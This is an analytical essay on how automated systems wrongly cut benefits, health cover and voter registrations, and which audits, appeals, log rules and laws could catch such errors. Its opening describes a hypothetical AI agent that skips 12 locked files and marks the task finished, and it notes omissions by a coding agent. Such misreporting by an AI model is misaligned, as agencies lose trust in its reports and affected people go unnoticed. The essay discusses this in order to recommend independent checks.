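Suppose an agency has an AI agent enter 500 changes of address, and 12 of the files are locked because another office is using them. The agent changes 488 and marks the task as finished. The next renewal forms for the other 12 people go to their old addresses, and months later the agency records that they failed to reply. English GP practices lost patients from screening lists in much the same way. The practices could not see that a registration was incomplete, and nobody noticed for about sixteen years.

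OpenAI's tests did not involve benefits casework either, and the company found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. An agency can also easily check for omissions without relying on the agent's own report, by counting the records that changed and comparing the total with the number it sent.

If many agencies use the same model, they may all make the same error. Agencies have relied, without much thought, on the fact that two of them rarely make the same mistake about the same person, and a shared model weakens this check. Suppose the Medicaid office and the food-aid office each misread 2% of payslips. If their errors are independent, both will misread the same payslip in about 4 cases out of 10,000. If both use one model, they could misread the same 200 payslips, and a comparison of their records would find no discrepancies.

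Eligibility systems already depend on few suppliers. In Tolbert and colleagues' survey, 30 states planned to adapt their systems for the work rule with existing suppliers, and 16 of them use Deloitte. NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* describes similar faults in two states where the firm works. In Michigan, mental health organisations complained in 2024 that the system was moving disabled people from full Medicaid into a plan that covers only family planning and related services. In Texas in 2023, a young woman with Down syndrome who was recovering from jaw surgery ended up in a similar limited programme.

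Neither case involved a language model, and two states are weak evidence of a common cause. Deloitte replies that each state owns its system and has it built to its own specifications. That defence would be harder to make if a supplier used the same language model in every state. In October 2026, Democratic senators called for stricter federal rules after a year examining Deloitte and other suppliers (Liss and Pradhan, 2026, *Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems*).

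### What people do with automated advice

Agencies usually answer worries about AI errors by promising that a person will make the final decision. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how well people use a model's advice. In mid-2025 they gave 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food aid to 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who help people apply. The researchers built the questions around errors that auditors find in real cases, and two experts confirmed each answer.

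A control group of 31 caseworkers worked alone, while the other 94 saw a suggested answer with every question. The suggestions were presented as a chatbot's, but the researchers had written them into the test to control their accuracy, which ranged from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers working alone got 49% of questions right, and those with suggestions averaged 70%. Even the least accurate suggestions raised scores by 8 points on average. The typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without.

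But the caseworkers could not tell good advice from bad. How accurate they thought their chatbot was had almost no correlation (0.04) with how accurate it had been. The table covers the 35 questions that some participants saw with a wrong suggestion. Its last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of suggestions that must be right for caseworkers to do as well with the chatbot as without it.

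| Questions | Right without a suggestion | Right with a correct suggestion | Right with a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

Almost any chatbot helps caseworkers with hard questions, because people do badly on them alone. On easy questions, a chatbot has to be right about 80% of the time before it helps, though this figure is rough because the study had only four easy questions. The chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers answered 85% of the study's questions correctly, slightly above that threshold.

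Suppose officials review the 200 wrong refusals from the earlier example, the cases are as simple as the easy questions, and the officials respond as these caseworkers did. They would correct about 60 refusals and uphold the other 140. Without seeing the model's proposals, they would have decided about 150 of the cases correctly. Real officials should do better, because they know their own programme more thoroughly than outreach workers who cover a dozen, but they may also have less time. One registration officer in West Bengal had a workload that left him about seven seconds per summons.

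Caseworkers also ignored good advice. With the most accurate chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, caseworkers still answered only 76% of questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues attribute this to a lack of trust and suggest showing the exact policy text behind each suggestion. That would also help caseworkers who read the text catch wrong suggestions.

Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles, reports an average improvement of 40% in a randomised trial. That is close to a 21-point gain on a base of 49%, so both figures probably come from the same experiment. The evaluation also included a 14-week pilot in real offices, where chatbot use tended to decline.

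Other experiments have produced conflicting results on the strength of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated advice too readily. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. When experts did a task from their own work, the evidence was much weaker or absent. This is good reason not to assume that every official will simply approve what the system recommends.

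But an official who knows that a system is wrong can still follow it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) works through a scenario involving Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefits. The public register of algorithms stresses that the caseworker makes the final decision. One participant objected that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and may have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff whenever they depart from Avola's recommendation. Nobody has measured the effect in this case, but the incentive to avoid the effort and risk of disagreeing with the software resembles the one that led a booth-level officer in West Bengal to deliver every notice.

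### AI errors in a review of an automated system

The people who check an automated system can introduce AI errors of their own. Australia's employment department, DEWR, paid Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars to review the compliance system that had unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments, and published the review in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. That book and several other works in the references did not exist, and the review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

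In October DEWR published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model from OpenAI. The Associated Press reported that Deloitte would repay part of its fee. DEWR maintained that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. The invented references do not mean that Deloitte was wrong about the software, but they show that neither the firm nor the department had checked the footnotes of a report meant to establish whether a system could be trusted.

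This error came to light within months because the report was public and readers could check whether the book existed. Rudge knew enough to spot the error, like the Missouri clerk who recognised a citizen on her list of suspected noncitizens. When a benefits file contains an invented wage, only the claimant would recognise it as wrong, and she may never see the figure.

### Using AI to find errors sooner

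AI lowers the cost of reading files, so an agency could check every file instead of a sample. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) estimates what this might achieve in American food aid, using a simulation based on state auditors' reviews of real cases from 2024. It compares ways of choosing which cases an experienced worker should check before the state pays. One ranks cases by a statistical risk score. Another has a language model read each file and flag specific discrepancies, such as a wage that differs from the payslip.

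Using risk scores and flags together brought 26 of the 27 jurisdictions with high payment error rates below the 6% limit at which federal penalties start. Risk scores alone did so in 25, but typically took about seven times as much staff time as the combination. Flags alone did so in 19. These results assume that the model finds 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags are right, which nobody has yet tested in a benefits office. When Chohlas-Wood varied which kinds of error the model could detect, flags alone could bring between 14 and 27 jurisdictions below the limit. According to the study, the real accuracy of such a tool is an open question.

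Even the most generous version of the simulation assumes that AI cannot detect a mistake caused by a wrong federal computer match, the error at the centre of many of these cases, because the file contains no sign of it. A language model reviewing the invented case of Anna Reyes would have found a wage record with her name and date of birth, an income above the limit and a correct calculation. It would have needed a second source, such as her own payslips, to find the error.

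The simulation also concerns payments, and the data contain only households that received aid. Chohlas-Wood warns that wrong flags could delay approvals or lead to burdensome requests for documents. He also cautions that the study does not establish whether the tools would reduce wrongful refusals. An agency could use the same tool to check refusals, but the federal penalty gives it no reason to.

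Some errors can be found without AI. HMRC's payroll records could have cleared more than 5,000 families, and an ordinary query could have listed children who lost Medicaid although their family's income was below the children's limit. Language models are more useful where the evidence is in free text. A model sorting HMRC's Child Benefit call notes by cause might have found dozens of parents who had come home through Dublin, but only after they began to call. Sorting call notes could not have found the women in England who never knew they had missed a screening invitation, because they had no reason to call.

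Automated systems are also easy to test. Before switching to a new model, an agency can run 10,000 past claims through both versions and have staff examine only the cases where the results differ. It can also resubmit the same claims with only the names swapped, which would expose the 200 refusals in the earlier example in an afternoon. Stewart proposes giving claimants the right to run a similar test by changing one fact to see whether the decision changes.

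An agency could also use a model to test its notices by giving it each standard letter and asking which household size and income limit the decision used. If the model cannot find the household size, a parent will not find it either. The model could not have found it in the letter Florida sent to Jennifer V. A correct answer proves less, because a model trained on thousands of official letters may understand one that a worried parent would not. These uses are still expectations, whereas the gain in caseworkers' accuracy has been measured.

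Claimants could also use AI to work out what has gone wrong. *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* (Guarino) describes a chatbot trial by Propel, which makes an app for people on food aid. The chatbot helps users whose benefits have not arrived find the cause and decide what to do next, which is where most of the people in these cases got stuck. When one user switched to Haitian Creole mid-conversation, the chatbot continued in it. The trial was small enough for staff to take over whenever a case needed it, which would be much harder in a service for millions.

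## What the cases have in common, and the oversight that follows

The table below compares the eight main errors. Detection latency in the Medicaid row starts from the first cancellations. The Michigan row has one combined figure because it is unclear when the agency learned of its error.

| Case | Cause | Detection latency | Response time | Who found it | Last useful date | What a correction could restore |
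|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, England | A new written age limit did not match the software | 3 years 9 months | About 3 months | The screening agency, while checking something else | Unknown, and different for each woman | A late scan |
| Fraud findings, Michigan | Averaged wages, with silence treated as intent | Up to 22 months, including the response | See previous column | Probably accused claimants and a television station | 30 days after the notice, for an appeal | The money, though some people were already bankrupt |
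| Cancelled payments, Australia | The law changed and the software did not | 17 months | Almost 10 months | Outside lawyers advising on another matter | The next fortnightly payment | About four weeks' money, for those who could show a loss |
| Medicaid renewals, United States | Software tested households instead of individuals | Up to 5 months | Weeks to stop most cancellations | The federal agency CMS, which did not say how | The date of the treatment | Cover and unpaid bills, but no missed treatment |
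| Child Benefit, United Kingdom | Missing return journeys, and a payroll check that HMRC had moved | About 10 weeks | 2 to 4 weeks | Claimants, MPs and reporters | The next rent day | All of the money |
| Citizenship checks, Texas | Outdated citizenship entries | About 2 months | About 7 months | County officials | Election day | The registration, but no missed vote |
| Inactive voters, Mississippi | Credit-bureau addresses | Zero if the 2024 trial counts, otherwise about 8 months | No general correction before the November 2026 election | County election commissioners | Election day | Active status, but no missed vote |
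| Voter roll, West Bengal | Misread old rolls and rigid family rules | Days | No general correction before the April 2026 election | The state's electoral office | 21 or 27 April 2026, for winning an appeal | About 1,500 registrations before the vote |

### Patterns and exceptions

In seven of the eight cases, the software did almost exactly what its designers had told it to do, and the error lay in a rule, an outdated record or a guess about what a missing record meant. The exception is West Bengal, where the computer also misread the old rolls. In the other seven cases, testing the software against its own specification would have found nothing wrong. Australia's employment department ran that kind of test and did not find the problem.

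In four cases the public body treated a missing reply or record as a fact about the person. Michigan inferred an intent to defraud from an unanswered questionnaire, and HMRC inferred emigration from a flight with no recorded return. American states ended children's Medicaid over unreturned forms that they had no right to ask for. Texas counties cancelled the registrations of voters who did not answer a letter.

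Errors discovered early were often not corrected early. In all three election cases, some officials knew of the errors within months, but voters were still affected long afterwards. County officials in Texas and Mississippi could correct their own lists, but the data and the instructions came from the state. HMRC, by contrast, ran the scheme it had to stop, and MPs were pressing it. CMS could withhold money from states that did not act. Lack of power doesn't explain the delay in Australia well, because one department knew of the errors and had the power to act, yet still took almost ten months.

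In every case except the Medicaid household error, someone had also pointed out the weakness, or a very similar one, before the public body corrected anything. Most of these warnings went to people who had no duty to answer them. At HMRC, staff decided in a workshop to move the payroll check, and they had "felt empowered" to decide this at a working level, according to the National Audit Office. An agency could keep a list of open warnings and name an official who must accept or reject each one in writing by a set date. This would cost very little and might have led to a faster response in Australia and Mississippi.

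### Do outsiders find more errors than internal checks?

The eight cases give only weak support to the idea that outsiders find the errors. In Michigan and in the Child Benefit case, the alarm came mainly from the people affected, with help from reporters or politicians. In four others, a different public body or an adviser raised it. In England and West Bengal, the organisations responsible found the errors themselves. People outside the team running the system found six of the eight, but with so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%.

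Including five smaller errors from the same places lowers the share found by outsiders to eight out of thirteen. Louisiana's staff spotted their own mistake within an evening, and Australian staff found both the Penalty Zone fault and the miscounted four weeks. Patients discovered the unfinished GP registrations in England, and outside groups reported the fault that ended Medicaid too early for mothers in Texas.

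These cases are not a fair sample. Errors that an agency finds and fixes quickly seldom reach a newspaper, so successful internal checks are under-represented. The research has the same problem. Johnson and colleagues chose their 40 disputed algorithms partly by how much public information existed about each. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes, which they found partly by searching an AI incident database for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "petition". They also drew candidates from Johnson's list, so the two studies are not independent.

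The known cases exclude errors that nobody has discovered, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose 100 errors begin every year, and people find half of them after one year and the other half after ten. A list of known errors compiled after five years would include only those found after one year, so the average detection latency would appear to be one year, when the true average is five and a half. The unfinished GP registrations are a real example of slow detection, having taken about sixteen years to come to light.

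Every successful check, whoever made it, compared the system with something outside it. The English agency looked at the ages of women in national data. Outside lawyers in Australia compared the cancellations with the current law, and Texas counties compared the flags with licence records. Agencies that compared a system only with its own rules found nothing.

### Safeguards before the loss

An agency that asks before acting lets people report an error before they lose anything. The drawback is that ineligible people keep receiving money, or stay on a roll, until the reply is due. At the end of October 2025, HMRC opened about 370 Child Benefit enquiries without suspending payments. It did a basic payroll check first and used a shorter letter. In 2026 it made asking first the rule. But asking first doesn't help people who never receive the letter, and if the agency treats their silence as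 an answer, it only delays the harm by a month.

The letter should therefore be sent by a route that does not depend on the disputed record, so that errors are discovered sooner for the cost of extra postage. Mississippi is the clearest case, because counties there wrote to the address that was in doubt. Two routes that each reach 80% of people would together reach 96% if their failures were unrelated, but someone who has moved is hard to reach by any letter. The second route should therefore be of a different kind, such as a text message or a notice on the pharmacy's screen. Many people who lost Medicaid learned of it from a pharmacy or other provider anyway. The screen could also give the reason and the deadline, though the pharmacist would then see private information. Such a notice could not have helped the women in England, because no decision triggered one. The programme could instead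 have told each woman at every screening when to expect the next letter.

A *staged rollout with a stopping rule* limits how many people an error can reach before anyone discovers it. It may also delay detection, since fewer people are affected and fewer complain, which is probably one reason HMRC's pilot raised no alarm. The stopping rule has to make up for this delay, and we can test one using the National Audit Office's weekly figures. From early August to late September 2025, HMRC handled between 2 and 10 calls a week for every 100 open enquiries. In the week beginning 29 September, it handled 13. A rule to pause above 10 would have stopped the rollout at the end of that week, after about 9,600 enquiries. HMRC eventually suspended payments to 23,794 families, so the rule would have spared about 14,200 of them, more than 8,000 of whom were probably entitled to the money.

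A threshold is easy to choose in hindsight. A limit of 9 would have stopped the rollout in mid-August, after fewer than 1,000 enquiries, but it might also stop a sound scheme whose letters were hard to follow. HMRC tracked the number of calls, which it had expected to rise as the scheme grew. Dividing calls by open enquiries allows for that growth. In the second rollout, which HMRC capped at 50 new cases a week, staff checked every case instead. Stopping at a threshold and checking every case both delay savings.

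A *freeze before a deadline*, like the American rule against systematic removals from voter rolls in the last 90 days before a federal election, does not shorten any interval, but it leaves people enough time to act before the last useful date. The freeze should last at least as long as the agency takes to respond and correct the error. Texas showed that 90 days is barely enough. In West Bengal, the tribunals were due to start work two days before the rolls froze, which gave people no protection. The drawback of a freeze is that ineligible people stay on the list until the deadline has passed, unless officials have specific evidence about an individual.

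### Safeguards after the loss

*Benefits that continue during an appeal* protect people for as long as it takes to respond to an error and repair it. Under federal rules, people who ask for a hearing before their Medicaid is due to end can normally keep it until the decision. If they lose, the state may try to recover the cost. But the state normally has to give only ten days' notice, so the protection fails if the letter goes to an old address, as Anna Reyes's did in the invented case.

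West Bengal's government is testing a similar arrangement for welfare, but it protects only people who appealed against their removal from the voter roll. Continuing benefits until the appeal period ends, whether or not the person has appealed, would also protect people who are slow to reply, but it would mean paying every ineligible person until then.

*Automatic repair* is faster because the people affected don't have to learn of the error, apply and prove a loss. American states restored about 420,000 people's Medicaid in less than five months without asking for evidence. In Australia, 604 people had received compensation 17 months after the department paused the cancellations. Automatic repair also restores benefits to some people who had no right to them, a drawback CMS accepted.

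Johnson and colleagues found a few other cases of mass repair. British exam boards withdrew every school-leaving grade that an algorithm had assigned in 2020 and used teachers' assessments instead. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to every family that an algorithm had wrongly flagged for benefit fraud. A flat payment avoids disputes over proof, but it can be far too much for some families and too little for others.

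*Time limits that run from discovery* move the last useful date. They would cover people whom the seizure rule in the Bauserman case left out, but would create uncertainty about what each person knew and when. An agency can remove most of that uncertainty by writing to everyone affected, explaining the error, and starting the limit from the date of that letter. People who never receive a letter would need a long outer limit, which only works if the agency still has the records.

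### How many decisions to audit

An agency that waits for complaints will learn of some errors late and of others never. A random audit finds them on a schedule. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* decisions contains no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the sample must be large enough to bring that figure down to 5%:

*n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln (1 − p).*

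| Share of decisions that are wrong | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing three by the error rate gives nearly the same answers. At an hour each, 149 reviews would take one person about four weeks, and 2,995 would take more than a year and a half. The ordinary mistakes in English breast screening affected about 550 women a year out of some 350,000 due an invitation, or 0.16%. A random audit would have had to check about 1,900 records to be likely to find one of these mistakes.

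These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error. If she recognises half of them, a 2% error rate looks like 1%, and she needs 299 cases instead of 149. If she applies the same faulty rule as the computer, no sample is large enough to reveal the errors. Michigan's staff worked from the software's decision rules, so having more of them check cases would have confirmed its findings. Reviewers need a second source, such as payslips or a phone call to the person.

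Small groups need samples of their own. Suppose an agency's software misreads a kind of name that 1% of claimants have, wrongly refuses 10% of those claimants, and makes no other mistakes. The overall error rate is 0.1%, so a random sample of all decisions would need to include 2,995 to have a 95% chance of containing at least one error. A random sample drawn only from the affected group would need 29. An auditor who sampled 149 decisions from the whole list would have about a 14% chance of seeing any error, and would probably report no problem.

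Northern Ireland was such a group in the Child Benefit scheme. It accounted for 826 of the 23,794 enquiries, and 90% of the families involved were entitled to the money. A sample of 29 cases from Northern Ireland would have included about 26 entitled families, compared with 17 in a sample of the same size from the whole rollout. The National Audit Office has recommended that HMRC analyse how the risks differ between groups of claimants. To do this, an agency must first guess which groups matter. Based on these cases, place, type of name, language and family size would be a reasonable start.

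An audit also has to draw on a list that includes everyone the error could have affected. A sample of refusals can't include women who were never invited to screening, so to find them the auditor has to start from a list of everyone who should have been invited.

A random audit can also measure how many errors go unreported. If reviewers find 40 wrong refusals and only 10 of those people had complained, about a quarter of wrongly refused people complain. An agency with 300 justified complaints should expect about 1,200 errors in total.

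### Keeping the logs

A reviewer can reconstruct a decision months or years later only if the agency kept a log of it. The log should record the data the system used and where each item came from, the version of the rule or model, the result, any changes staff made, and the address the notice went to. HMRC could not tell the auditors how many families had received its long form, because it could not easily extract the data.

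The EU's 2024 AI Act will require public bodies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. This minimum is much too short for errors like these. Australia's department learned of its error after 17 months, so logs kept for only six months would not have covered the first 11. In England, where detection took 45 months, about 87% of the period would have been missing.

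A sensible retention period is the longest time an error could plausibly go undetected plus the time needed to respond, repair and settle claims. Six years would have covered nearly all the cases in the table until the agencies finished their own repairs, although West Bengal's appeals may take longer. No ordinary retention period would have covered the sixteen years of unfinished GP registrations. A simple list of the unfinished registrations would have worked better in that case.

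Storing the logs is cheap. An agency that makes 1.2 million decisions a year and keeps 10 kilobytes on each needs 12 gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone. The more serious risk is to privacy, because the logs hold wages, diagnoses and journeys, and the longer the agency keeps them, the more a thief or a curious employee can find. The agency can keep the logs apart from its working files, restrict access to auditors and appeals staff, and delete them when the retention period ends.

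American federal agencies have more freedom. In August 2026 the National Archives issued guidance on when agencies should preserve AI material as official records. According to *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026), using AI does not automatically create such a record, and there is no "one size fits all" approach. An agency could therefore decide that it need not keep the log of a disputed decision.

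Among the lawsuits over automated decisions that had ended, Stewart found that claimants succeeded in 101 of 109 cases where they had some access to evidence, and in 1 of 11 where they had none. He warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases get that far, so it does not show that access causes success. Even so, nobody can use a log as evidence after the agency has deleted it.

### Hearings before benefits end: two Supreme Court cases

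The constitutional law on cutting off public benefits in the United States rests largely on two cases from the 1970s. New York City used to tell welfare recipients that their aid would end and let them object in writing, but held a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that a hearing must come first. It reasoned that a person who is entitled to aid may have nothing to live on while she waits, and that having to find food and rent money makes it harder for her to contest the decision. She must be able to speak in person, question witnesses and bring a lawyer at her own expense. An impartial official must then decide on the evidence and give reasons.

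The Court limited that principle in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed a questionnaire and medical reports, and he argued that he should have had a hearing beforehand. The justices rejected his claim by six votes to two, after weighing three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
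- the cost to the government, including the administrative burden.

Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so the majority expected recipients to have other support more often than people on welfare. Officials could assess medical reports on paper, and a person who won later would receive full back pay. Justice William Brennan dissented, objecting that the Eldridge family had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped.

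The Court also faced the problem of choosing a base for an error rate. Officials had reversed 58.6% of the decisions that people took to a hearing, but only 3.3% of all decisions. For the same reason, West Bengal's 91% success rate on appeal cannot be taken as the error rate for all exclusions.

The reasoning in *Mathews* does not apply well to false matches. The majority trusted routine documents, and a false match looks like one. It also relied on back pay, which does not remedy a missed vote or a cancelled operation. But the Court's second factor also allows for safeguards much cheaper than a hearing. Anna Reyes needed only a clerk to compare the wage record with her payslips, which would have taken a few minutes and removed most of the risk.

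### The EU's rules on AI in benefits decisions

The AI Act classes AI systems as *high-risk* if public authorities use them to assess who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples close to these cases. A system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud is high-risk even if a person investigates every flag, because the flag itself can lead to delay or suspension. A system that suggests invitations to breast screening and checks who is eligible is also high-risk. A tool that only identifies people in need of preventive care is not, provided nobody uses it to exclude anyone.

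The Commission treats some supporting tools as exempt, including those that translate applications or summarise medical reports, as long as a caseworker reviews the material. It reasons that translation does not decide eligibility. The West Bengal case casts some doubt on this, since converting names from Bengali to English letters determined who came under suspicion.

According to the European Commission, an authority that uses a high-risk system must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must tell people when such a system is involved in decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the regulator without undue delay. This duty addresses the kind of delay that lasted almost ten months in Australia. But Article 26, which contains these duties, sets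 no minimum time for examining a case, so an official who spends seven seconds on each signature might still count as oversight. It also does not require the authority to reopen past decisions, so it speeds up the response but leaves correcting those decisions to other laws.

Most of the software in these cases would probably fall outside the Act anyway, because the law does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, such as dividing wages by 13. The boundary is unclear, since the amended Act's list of technologies for certification includes expert systems, which work from encoded rules. The entry on benefits and services does not mention voter rolls.

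The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the new dates and attributes the delay to late technical standards and unready national authorities.

| Date | What applies to AI in benefits decisions |
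|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems that enter service from then on, or whose design changes significantly after it |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

A benefits office that starts using a system in November 2027 and does not change the system's design therefore has until August 2030 to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) interprets the dates the same way.

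The amendments also help with audits of small groups. An auditor checking whether software treats people of one religion or ethnic origin worse has to know who belongs to that group, and European privacy law tightly restricts such data. The European Parliament and Council extended an existing exception for suppliers to the public bodies that use their systems, which may now also process this data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if strictly necessary and under strict safeguards, and they are not required to run these tests.

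### American federal rules on high-impact AI

In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, governs federal agencies' use of AI. It counts AI as *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies had 365 days to put minimum safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. The safeguards include testing before use, monitoring for harm, staff training, fail-safes and a way to appeal, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

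The deadline passed on 3 April 2026 with mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required details for 90 high-impact uses. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified some of their uses as not high-impact, which exempted those uses from the safeguards. The State Department listed no information about an established appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. As of FedScoop's report, Health and Human Services, which is responsible for Medicaid, and Homeland Security, which is responsible for the citizenship checks, had not published updated inventories.

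An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard that would seriously impede critical operations. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short and the officer certifies them, and people should be able to opt out where possible. That exemption matters because the Child Benefit pilot, a small, time-limited trial, stopped payments to 1,411 families who were entitled to them.

The memorandum's biggest gap is that it binds only federal agencies. States and counties make most Medicaid, unemployment and voter-roll decisions in the United States, so the officials who ended people's coverage or registrations in these cases would not have had to follow it.

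### The objection from cost and wrongful inclusion

All of this costs money and leaves ineligible people enrolled. Fraud and error accounted for 2% of Child Benefit spending in 2024–25, and the auditor general qualified his opinion on HMRC's accounts because of it. The money comes from other taxpayers, and people who see fraud go unchecked may stop supporting the benefit.

How much weight this objection deserves depends on how accurate the flags are. Suppose that a share *q* of flagged people are ineligible and each receives a monthly benefit *b*. Asking first and paying for one more month costs *q × b* per flagged person, if the agency recovers nothing. It spares the other people, a share of 1 − *q*, whatever harm a suspension does to them beyond the money they later get back. Asking first is worth its cost if that harm, in money, is greater than

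*b × q ÷ (1 − q).*

An average family on Child Benefit receives about £170 a month. In the 2025 rollout, 39% of the families were ineligible, so the threshold was about £109 per entitled family. In the pilot, 61% were ineligible and the threshold was about £266. If 95% of flags were correct, it would be £3,230, and suspending first would be easy to defend for a payment the agency can refund.

HMRC's average compensation payment of about £63 is below all three thresholds, but it covers only losses that families claimed and HMRC accepted. A family that missed a rent payment could easily have lost more than £109.

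Caution carries a different risk with voter rolls, where it means leaving doubtful names on the list. A vote by someone who is not entitled to it is also irreversible, and it cancels the vote of someone who is. The risk was small in Arizona's largest county, where investigators found only eight noncitizens who had voted in 16 years. It could have been large in West Bengal. If the judicial officers were right about all 2.7 million people they rejected, letting them vote would have added nearly 4% to the roll, enough to decide close seats.

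Justice Hugo Black objected in his *Goldberg* dissent that if the law makes it hard to remove people from welfare, governments will investigate much harder before admitting anyone, and people in need will wait longer for help. Stronger protection for current recipients could then increase wrongful refusals, which are harder to see because a refused applicant never appears on the rolls. None of these cases tests his prediction directly. An agency can watch for this effect by auditing refusals as carefully as it audits decisions to end benefits.

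### Matching the check to the loss

No agency can apply every safeguard to every decision. The cases suggest that, roughly, the less a later correction would restore, the more safeguards a decision should have.

| What a later correction restores | Examples | Check before the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | A small payment that the household can wait for | One good match, a clear notice and an automatic refund |
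| The money, but not the effects of going without it | Rent or food benefits, a seized tax refund | A second source, then a letter, with payment continuing until the reply is due |
| Part of the loss | Health cover | The same, plus a person who examines the evidence and a rule that silence alone does not end treatment |
| Nothing | A vote, an early diagnosis | Independent evidence about the individual, a freeze before the deadline, and a provisional route such as an affidavit ballot or an invitation in case of doubt |

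The same logic applies to people who should not be on the list. An agency can be quicker to stop a large payment to someone who has probably emigrated if it can easily restore the payment, and should be slower if the person would lose medical treatment. On this scale, HMRC's 2025 rollout applied the top row's check to families who belonged in the second row.

How reversible the harm is depends on the person as well as the benefit. Losing £170 for a month can inconvenience one family and get another evicted, and HMRC doesn't know which families are at risk. The agency can use the stricter check whenever it is in doubt, or ask in the letter whether the loss would cause hardship, though some people will exaggerate and others will be too proud to say.

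A loss in one system can also spread to another. West Bengal's government started using deletions from the voter roll to decide who receives welfare, so a person wrongly deleted could lose benefits as well as a vote. An agency can't judge how reversible its decision is without knowing who copies its records, so it should keep a list of those bodies and be required to send them corrections.

Some decisions are irreversible whichever way they go. If a city has one vacant flat and gives it to the wrong household, it can hardly move that household out, and the family that should have had it stays homeless. Delaying the decision leaves the flat empty. A stronger check is still useful, but the scale doesn't show which mistake is preferable, so elected politicians will have to choose.

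Agencies may also label a loss as reversible to save work. The American departments that reclassified their AI systems may have had good reasons, but the change also exempted them from the safeguards. A legislature or an independent auditor should therefore decide which row a decision belongs in.

The scale is least useful when an error produces no decision. No official chose to leave 5,261 patients off the English screening lists, so there was no point at which anyone could have applied a stronger check. The health service can find such people only by regularly comparing the complete lists of registered patients and of those it invites.
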